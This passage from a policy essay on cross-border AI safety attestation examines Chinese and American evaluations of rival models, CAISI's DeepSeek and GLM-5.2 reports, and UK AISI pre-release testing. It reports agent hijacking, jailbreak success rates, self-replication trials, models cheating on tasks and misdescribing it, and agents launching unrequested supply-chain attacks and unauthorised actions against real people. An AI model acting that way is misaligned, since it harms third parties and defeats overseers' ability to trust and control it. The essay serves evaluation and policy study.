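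After Chen's article, a Chinese institute that cleared Anthropic would be vouching for an American company whose model the intelligence minister had just presented as a danger. If this halved the chance that the hostile rival institute in the earlier example signs a clean finding, that chance would fall from 0.40 to 0.20 when the developer kept its commitment and from 0.05 to 0.025 when it did not. The likelihood ratio would still be 8, so a clean finding would be as convincing as before, but the institute would issue one in about 148 of 1,000 cases instead of 295. An adverse finding would be even weaker evidence than before, lowering a relying party's confidence from 70% to 66% instead of to 60%.

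### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have published evaluations that include American models. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) in 90%.

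Both models were tested on the same task with the same definition of success, and the Chinese one came out as more dangerous. This is evidence that a Chinese state university can publish a result that reflects badly on a Chinese company, but it is fairly weak evidence about attestation. Both models were open-weight, so the researchers needed nobody's permission, and Alibaba had not promised that its model would fail at the task.

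The Shanghai laboratory published a broader assessment in July 2025. It covered American and Chinese models and seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and self-replication. For each risk, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. It applied the same lines to every developer. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for unsupervised AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

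The common scale is encouraging, but no model failed the test outright, so it shows little about whether the laboratory would announce that a Chinese developer had crossed a red line, or whether it would be just as slow to accuse an American one. The models also date from well before Mythos. Identical thresholds don't guarantee an identical test, because an outside laboratory can access a closed American model only as a customer does, with the safeguards on, whereas it can download the open-weight Chinese models and remove their safeguards.

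CAICT's benchmark also has a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*). An American model could score badly there simply by describing Taiwan as most foreign newspapers do, while a Chinese model trained to satisfy the CAC would pass. Using the same benchmark for both would therefore favour the Chinese model. An agreement could leave that category out, but it would have to say so explicitly, because the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security" and officials commonly take it to include the security of the political system.

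Chinese ministries also publish their own findings. In July 2026, according to Dima, MIIT announced that it had found security risks in certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A relying party should give this finding very little weight on its own, because it is an adverse finding from a rival government. If the ministry published enough detail for others to reproduce the fault, they could assess it without having to judge the ministry's credibility.

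### A front or a channel

Sceptics can see CnAISDA as a diplomatic front. It arrived just in time for a summit, its first website was only in English, and it had no staff. One host of its July workshop belongs to the Communist Party's foreign-language publishing group. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's work on AI governance may have been "more performative than substantive", but argue that Beijing gains influence over standards and markets anyway.

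The more generous interpretation is that its founders deliberately kept it at a distance from the state. A formal agency would have had to belong to one ministry, offending the others. Several groups had been competing to become China's institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the design political pragmatism. The distance also lets British and American scientists attend a Tsinghua workshop without opening negotiations with the Chinese state, and delegation members from both countries went to the one in July. Some of the people involved, including Yao and Zeng, were warning about catastrophic risks before doing so brought any diplomatic advantage.

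Both accounts can be true, since a government may support sincere people because they make a good impression abroad. The more generous account is probably the better guide for exchanging test methods. Attestation also needs an official who answers for the statement, which neither account provides. Chan makes a related point about the talks with Washington in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). "It matters a lot to have the official dialogue," he said, because experts need a "green light from the top in China". CnAISDA has enough approval to talk, but it has never had to find out whether it may report that a Chinese company broke an agreement.

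### Accepting and refusing its word

An American developer should give a CnAISDA statement clearing a Chinese competitor less weight than the lenient home institute's 77%. That figure applies to an institute that discovers a fair share of breaches, but CnAISDA would see only what the competitor chose to show one of CnAISDA's members. The statement would deserve more weight if the CAC also signed it and described the access it had obtained.

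Letting the association examine an American company would be harder still, and the first obstacles are on the American side. BAAI is on the US Entity List, so a company needs a licence to send it technology covered by US export controls. The US government had already objected when Anthropic gave an organisation with Party ties access to Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so even a test of a public product would need an exception. An American developer could answer questions about its methods or let a Chinese team watch a test in a third country, but it could hardly hand over an unreleased model without the US government's explicit consent.

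A Chinese developer could probably refuse CnAISDA easily. DeepSeek is not a member, and the association has no known power to enter its offices or demand its records. Refusing the CAC would be harder for a company that needs the agency's approval to launch its next product. It would also be hard for Chinese companies to refuse if CnAISDA cleared an American rival and Beijing then told them to hold back in return. Their engineers might think the finding was worthless, but they would be arguing with the regulator that decides whether they can launch.

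## Checking past assessments of rival countries' models

An institute's published work on a rival country's models is the best public evidence of how fairly it would treat a developer from that country. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five assessments of Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. Its reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are detailed enough for readers to separate what the evaluators measured from how the government presented it.

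### DeepSeek's 2025 models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight, and the other three are closed. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the comparison used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of which CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) adds that the evaluators ran the published weights themselves rather than using DeepSeek's own service.

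NIST's main finding was that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in hacking and software engineering. That December, CAISI reprinted many of the scores in a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so anyone can redo the comparison with a different American model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on five of the eight tests listed in that report.

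| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 scores lower than the best American model on all eight tests. It beats gpt-oss, the only American model that a company could download and run itself, on six tests and loses only on the two hacking tests. NIST's comparison of each country's best model is the natural one for somebody asking which country leads, but a company choosing a model for its own servers would have learned more from the comparison with gpt-oss, which favors V3.1.

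The security gaps were much larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent that reads it obey the attacker instead of the user. Agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In one test, according to Ticong, R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Other attacks would have given different percentages but probably would not have closed a gap that large.

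CAISI also ran the censorship test on American models, and NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were low, however. Ticong gives 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models, so an English-speaking user would have noticed little difference. CAISI included GPT-5 again when it repeated the test for the Kimi report, with more questions and in four languages. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and CAISI described it as "relatively uncensored" in English, Spanish and Arabic.

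The test was biased even though American models also took it, because it measured only how often models repeated the Chinese government's claims. A model that repeated the US government's claims instead would have scored perfectly. The "sensitive politics" category in CAICT's benchmark has the opposite bias.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a comparison with a single American model, which cost 35% less on average at a similar level of performance. Ticong identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but repeated attempts and extra steps raised the cost of finishing a task.

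The politics came mostly from officials above CAISI. CAISI carried out the evaluation in response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, so the White House had chosen whom CAISI would examine. Lutnick called the result an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own text was more cautious. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* quotes its warnings that the results were preliminary, that CAISI was not asserting any model's general superiority, and that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

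*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) calls the report a political hit piece. Eric Hartford makes "uncensored" open models, so he also has a stake. He points out that using DeepSeek's app sends data to China, whereas running the downloaded weights sends nothing. He says a report on the weights should not have warned about national security as though the two were the same. He also says the report contains no evidence of a backdoor or of spying. This matters because looking for backdoors is one of CAISI's duties, and Lutnick's warning could easily have led readers to assume the evaluators had found one.

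His complaint that CAISI compared no other open models is only partly right, because CAISI did test gpt-oss, though not Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models. He accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training. That may well be the cause, but a company would be harmed just the same if its customer-service agent emailed its passwords to a stranger.

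Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) lists public tests for software, science, mathematics and hijacking, so outsiders can repeat much of the work, but not the tests that CAISI built and kept private. The public part of the report therefore deserves considerably more weight than the private part.

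### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

CAISI's next report on DeepSeek made a narrower claim and did not quote a cabinet secretary. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and concluded in May that it was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluators used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were not public: PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

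| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
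| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To turn such a table into months, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

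A statistical fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, some of them older. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Finally, CAISI checks when American models reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

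V4 Pro's results are too uneven to be summarized well by a single ability score. It beat Opus 4.6, a model only about two months older, on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but fell well behind it in hacking, puzzles and PortBench. The overall gap therefore depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weights the five domains equally, so the single puzzle test counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. On plain averages, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 8 percentage points if the domains count equally and by about 5 if the nine tests do. Neither weighting is wrong, but with CAISI's, adding another mathematics test does not change the weight given to mathematics.

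DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found the same on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but found V4 Pro further behind on others. CAISI gives two reasons for preferring its own result. First, it committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores. Second, two of its tests were not public, so no developer could have trained on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The second reason explains only part of the gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking test, which CAISI has made public. Outsiders have only CAISI's statement as evidence for the first reason. CAISI could easily remove that doubt next time by publishing the list of tests, or a hash of it, before it starts testing.

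The hacking score also warrants some caution, because CAISI ran only part of the test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. Otherwise the set-up looks fair to DeepSeek. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result. Anyone with enough hardware can download V4 Pro and run the seven public benchmarks.

V4 Pro did well on price. CAISI looked for an American model that was not much weaker than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The selection rule excluded the expensive American models, against which V4 Pro would have looked even cheaper. CAISI reversed its finding of seven months earlier using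 a method that, if anything, favoured the American models.

The report has no safeguard, hijacking or censorship tests, so it does not show whether the weaknesses of 2025 remained. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro's safeguards failed almost completely under attack.

### Why other measurements give a smaller gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows Chinese models falling further behind, while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. It adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Several other measurements also put the gap below eight months, including those from Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,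 published in July. Another, in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), uses Artificial Analysis's index to match each model with the first closed one to reach the same score.

| Source | What it compares | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Chinese with American models | Five domains, with some non-public tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models | A broad index of benchmarks | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
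| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |

The difference between "Chinese" and "open-weight" probably matters least, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. The choice of tasks matters more, because a developer can be further behind in one skill than in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of four months on the general index and about seven on a test that uses photographs of half-built furniture.

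Results also depend on whether the developer could have seen the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That would explain most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight without any bias at CAISI. The gap can also look too wide if testers rent an open model from a hosting company and get a degraded copy, according to the same analysis. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on servers it controlled.

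The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. The gap narrows when an open model is released and then widens until the next one appears, so a comparison made on release day shows a smaller gap than a later one would. The gap in hacking has also been shrinking. UK AISI put it at six to ten months through most of 2025, then at four to seven months in July.

An American developer can't work out from any one of these figures how long it could wait for its rivals without falling behind. If it delayed its next model by six months while a Chinese rival carried on, it would be two months ahead by CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lead, but two months behind by Epoch AI's estimate of four months. A developer worried mainly about cyberattacks should start from UK AISI's figure, and one worried about general research ability should start from CAISI's.

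### GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and published the report in July despite the instruction to stop publishing. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative of the three because it covers safeguards as well as ability and describes how each American and Chinese model was set up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking.

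Those matches imply a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. The hacking estimate agrees with the lower end of UK AISI's range. The overall lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but China may not have gained that much on the United States, because part of the difference could come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as V4 Pro on most of the tests they shared, and slightly lower on PortBench (41.7% against 43.8%). It did better at hacking, which would raise its overall rating. But the rating may also be higher because the July report left out the abstract puzzles, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. CAISI may have had a practical reason for omitting them.

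Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have prepared for, CAISI measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and the model has to build an attack from it. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible goals, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

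CAISI took steps to let GLM-5.2 perform well. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it had installed the model correctly.

CAISI treated the two countries' models less equally when it tested safeguards. American developers add system-level safeguards to their models, such as separate filters that check each request. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with these safeguards turned off, which required the developers' help. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with the safeguards on, and the Chinese models with nothing added. CAISI's reason is that a person who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it at home gets no filters.

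That comparison is sensible for someone worried about what criminals can download. It is much less useful to a customer of Z.ai's own service, because CAISI did not use that service and says it might have given different results. The service may or may not have filters. Turning off the American filters for the ability tests is the right way to find out what the models can do, but it also makes the American lead larger than the public would experience.

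GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the evaluators added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may reply with nothing useful. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

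Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in the hijacking tests. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each of several situations, and none of them took control of the model. An automated system that kept improving its attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. Ten months after CAISI described one Chinese developer's agents as 12 times easier to hijack, it reported that another Chinese developer had largely fixed the weakness, at least against known attacks.

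Eight of the nine ability benchmarks are public, so a sceptic in Beijing could download GLM-5.2 and reproduce most of its scores. The sceptic would have trouble reproducing the American models' scores, because the developers do not sell the versions without filters. The hijacking test and the sets of hacking and biology requests are private, so the sceptic could check the finding that GLM-5.2 is capable but would have to trust CAISI's finding that its safeguards are weaker than those of the American models.

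Neither 2026 report includes a censorship test. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias, memo shows* describes a separate effort by the State and Commerce Departments to score how closely Chinese models follow the Party line. The government may therefore have such results but not publish them.

### Which results went against American interests

A finding that goes against an institute's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. To apply this to CAISI's record, a reader has to know which findings the US government wanted, and different people in it wanted incompatible ones. Lutnick wanted proof that American AI dominates, which a weak Chinese model provides. Officials and lawmakers who want tighter controls need Chinese models to look dangerous, and strong models look more dangerous than weak ones.

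People used the 2025 report in both ways within days. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from FDD, a Washington institute that focuses on national security, highlighted DeepSeek's near parity in science and mathematics and argued that existing export controls were insufficient. In April 2025, before CAISI had published anything on DeepSeek, the House committee on China estimated that the American lead was probably closer to three months than the often-quoted 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The committee recommended swift action to expand export controls.

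CAISI's statement that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model is therefore not clearly against its interest. Neither is its statement that V4 Pro was cheap, because lawmakers treat low prices as part of the threat. But its finding that a Chinese model resists hijacking attacks better than its peers doesn't help anyone arguing for a ban. CAISI published that finding in the summary on the second page, which is the best sign in the three reports that its staff will report a result that is inconvenient for everyone in Washington.

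This is only one result, and CAISI qualified it, writing "potentially more robust" and adding that anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. None of the three reports rates a Chinese model above the leading American ones on safety. That may accurately reflect the models, but it doesn't show whether officials would have allowed such a finding to be published.

### The House report of November 2026

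On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they recommended banning the models from federal systems and contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a programming tool built partly on a Moonshot model, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

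The foreword of the House Homeland Security Committee report says NIST identified a model from Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. If this refers to the July assessment, the foreword omits two qualifications. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities "when it was released". The unqualified claim would also have been out of date by November, because CAISI and UK AISI had by then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The foreword may instead refer to a later Zhipu model, since the preceding sentence is about the company's newest one.

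That sentence also repeats an unnamed American developer's claim that the newest Zhipu model can build complete attacks at about the level of Mythos Preview. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 scored well under half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Zhipu may have improved a great deal by September, but the claim comes from a competitor, whereas CAISI gives a method and a margin of error for its figure. The foreword presents the two together and concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. UK AISI's figures support that conclusion for hacking, even without the competitor's claim.

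In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, published by Lawfare, Tom Uren (2026) thinks the report is vague about what the models would do to the companies that use them. The report describes growing risks and warns that ordinary security evaluations might miss them, which Uren says could be true of any AI system. The companies in the investigation were already taking precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats all model output as untrusted and checks model files against their cryptographic hashes.

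The committees' warning would be a serious problem for attestation. If a Chinese model's dangers may lie where evaluations cannot find them, no clean result can reassure the committees, and a Chinese developer gains little by submitting to a test. The warning has a sound technical basis, because a hidden behaviour that appears only under rare conditions can escape testing. But it applies equally to American models, and a government that raised it only against foreign ones would be asking for something no developer could supply. Before giving access to its files, a Chinese developer would want to know what test result, if any, would change an American decision.

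### The limits of testing downloaded weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai and could not have been stopped by it. A rival institute can do good work under these conditions, and its motives matter less because other people can download the same files. An attestor would have neither advantage, because it would depend on the developer for access and would often be the only outsider to see the evidence.

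None of the three reports compares a developer's conduct with a promise it had made. If Z.ai had promised that its online service would not help anyone build a cyberattack, CAISI could not have determined whether Z.ai kept that promise. CAISI found that the bare model refused none of the ten attack-building tasks, but it never tested the service, where a filter might have blocked all ten. If Z.ai had instead promised not to release a model with the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, CAISI's report would have been good evidence of a breach, but it came out a month after the release, when anyone who wanted the weights could already have downloaded them.

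A promise about unreleased models would be even harder to verify. Z.ai could have had a much stronger model on its own computers in July without changing any of the numbers in CAISI's report.

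## What American developers already let foreign governments examine

Some American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have let UK AISI test models before launch, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. No Chinese developer is known to have done the same. The British arrangement shows how much access a company will give a foreign institute it trusts and how easily that access can end.

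### What UK AISI gets to see

The arrangement began between governments in April 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research and access to models, according to AISI's announcement. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the American half of the Sonnet test, publicly known jailbreaks got round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the institutes published that result. The American institute was therefore once willing to put its name to an unflattering finding about a developer from its own country.

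UK AISI now also deals with the companies directly. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it does not sell, internal security information and data from its classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

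A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol for a test in July to measure what the model could do without them.

It is unclear who makes the final decision on publication, or whether a developer always sees a finding first. The developer must at least hear about weaknesses it is expected to repair, since UK AISI lists helping companies strengthen their security as one of the work's two purposes. Letting the developer see findings early would do a relying party little harm, but giving it a veto would do a great deal, because it could then allow only favorable findings to be published.

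The institutes have also tended to publish after launch. The joint report on Sonnet appeared four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the joint report on o1 appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released that model. UK AISI published its most damaging result on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling it out. A rival that wanted to make its own restraint depend on these results would have learned of them too late to respond before the release.

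### Flattering and embarrassing results

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

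With only ten attempts each, two versions that could both finish the first attack 45% of the time would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on the second attack is better evidence that it had improved. But both versions had the same name, which is awkward for an attestor. If Anthropic had promised to release nothing that finished the first attack more than half the time, the April version would have passed and the May version would have failed.

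The table adds results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and from a separate study of cheating, described in Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. UK AISI counted a model as cheating when it took a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or banned by the rules.

| Model | 32-step attack completed | Expert hacking tasks solved | Runs in which it cheated |
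|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 68.6% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 12.6% |

The first two columns of results did not embarrass anybody. Anthropic was already saying that Mythos was too powerful for general release, and the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, sent the week after Anthropic announced the model, called it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model UK AISI had previously assessed. A company that sells powerful models may be glad to have a government confirm their power, so these results are weak evidence that UK AISI will act against a developer's interests.

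The last column is stronger evidence because it covers results that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have chosen to publicize. UK AISI ran each model 475 times and published the cheating rates in July, with the models named. When asked afterwards about what they had done, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

The September finding on Astra was worse for OpenAI. UK AISI tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on off-limits targets without being asked, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The rate for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

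A different simulation ranked the same two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious warnings about Astra's conduct across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse in a hacking exercise. But a rival that saw only one result would have been misled about whether OpenAI's models were becoming safer. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

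UK AISI has also published its own failures. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a hacking test. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI says that two of these actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the test's instructions had named several systems as out of scope. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

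UK AISI disclosed this, to its credit, but it had also given the agents live internet access. A developer that hands over a model with its filters off has to trust the evaluator to contain it. Between allies, a lapse like this leads to an apology and a blog post, but if an American model had attacked real companies from a laboratory in Shanghai, the US government would have had to decide whether the attack was an accident.

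### Washington's interruptions

The June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was the first interruption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries. Washington let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group on 26 June and lifted the whole order less than three weeks after imposing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

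UK AISI may have contributed to its own exclusion. The day after the models' launch, the head of its red team said publicly that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across almost any request. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that this remark prompted the order. Other accounts, which seem better supported, attribute the order to the call from Amazon's chief executive. Still, an evaluator in this position could reasonably wonder whether it will lose access if it announces a weakness it has found.

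Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director asked later in September for new models to be held back from Britain, and that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

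On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news without comment from Trump's representatives or either company. In about four months, Washington had closed British access, reopened it, asked developers to delay it and apparently dropped the request. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release during this period, according to the Cabinet Office's statement in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which suggests that British access was never completely cut off.

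Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride's argument is more troubling for attestation, because a British law could make testing a condition of selling in Britain but could not force the US government to let an unreleased model leave the country.

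### From testing to attestation

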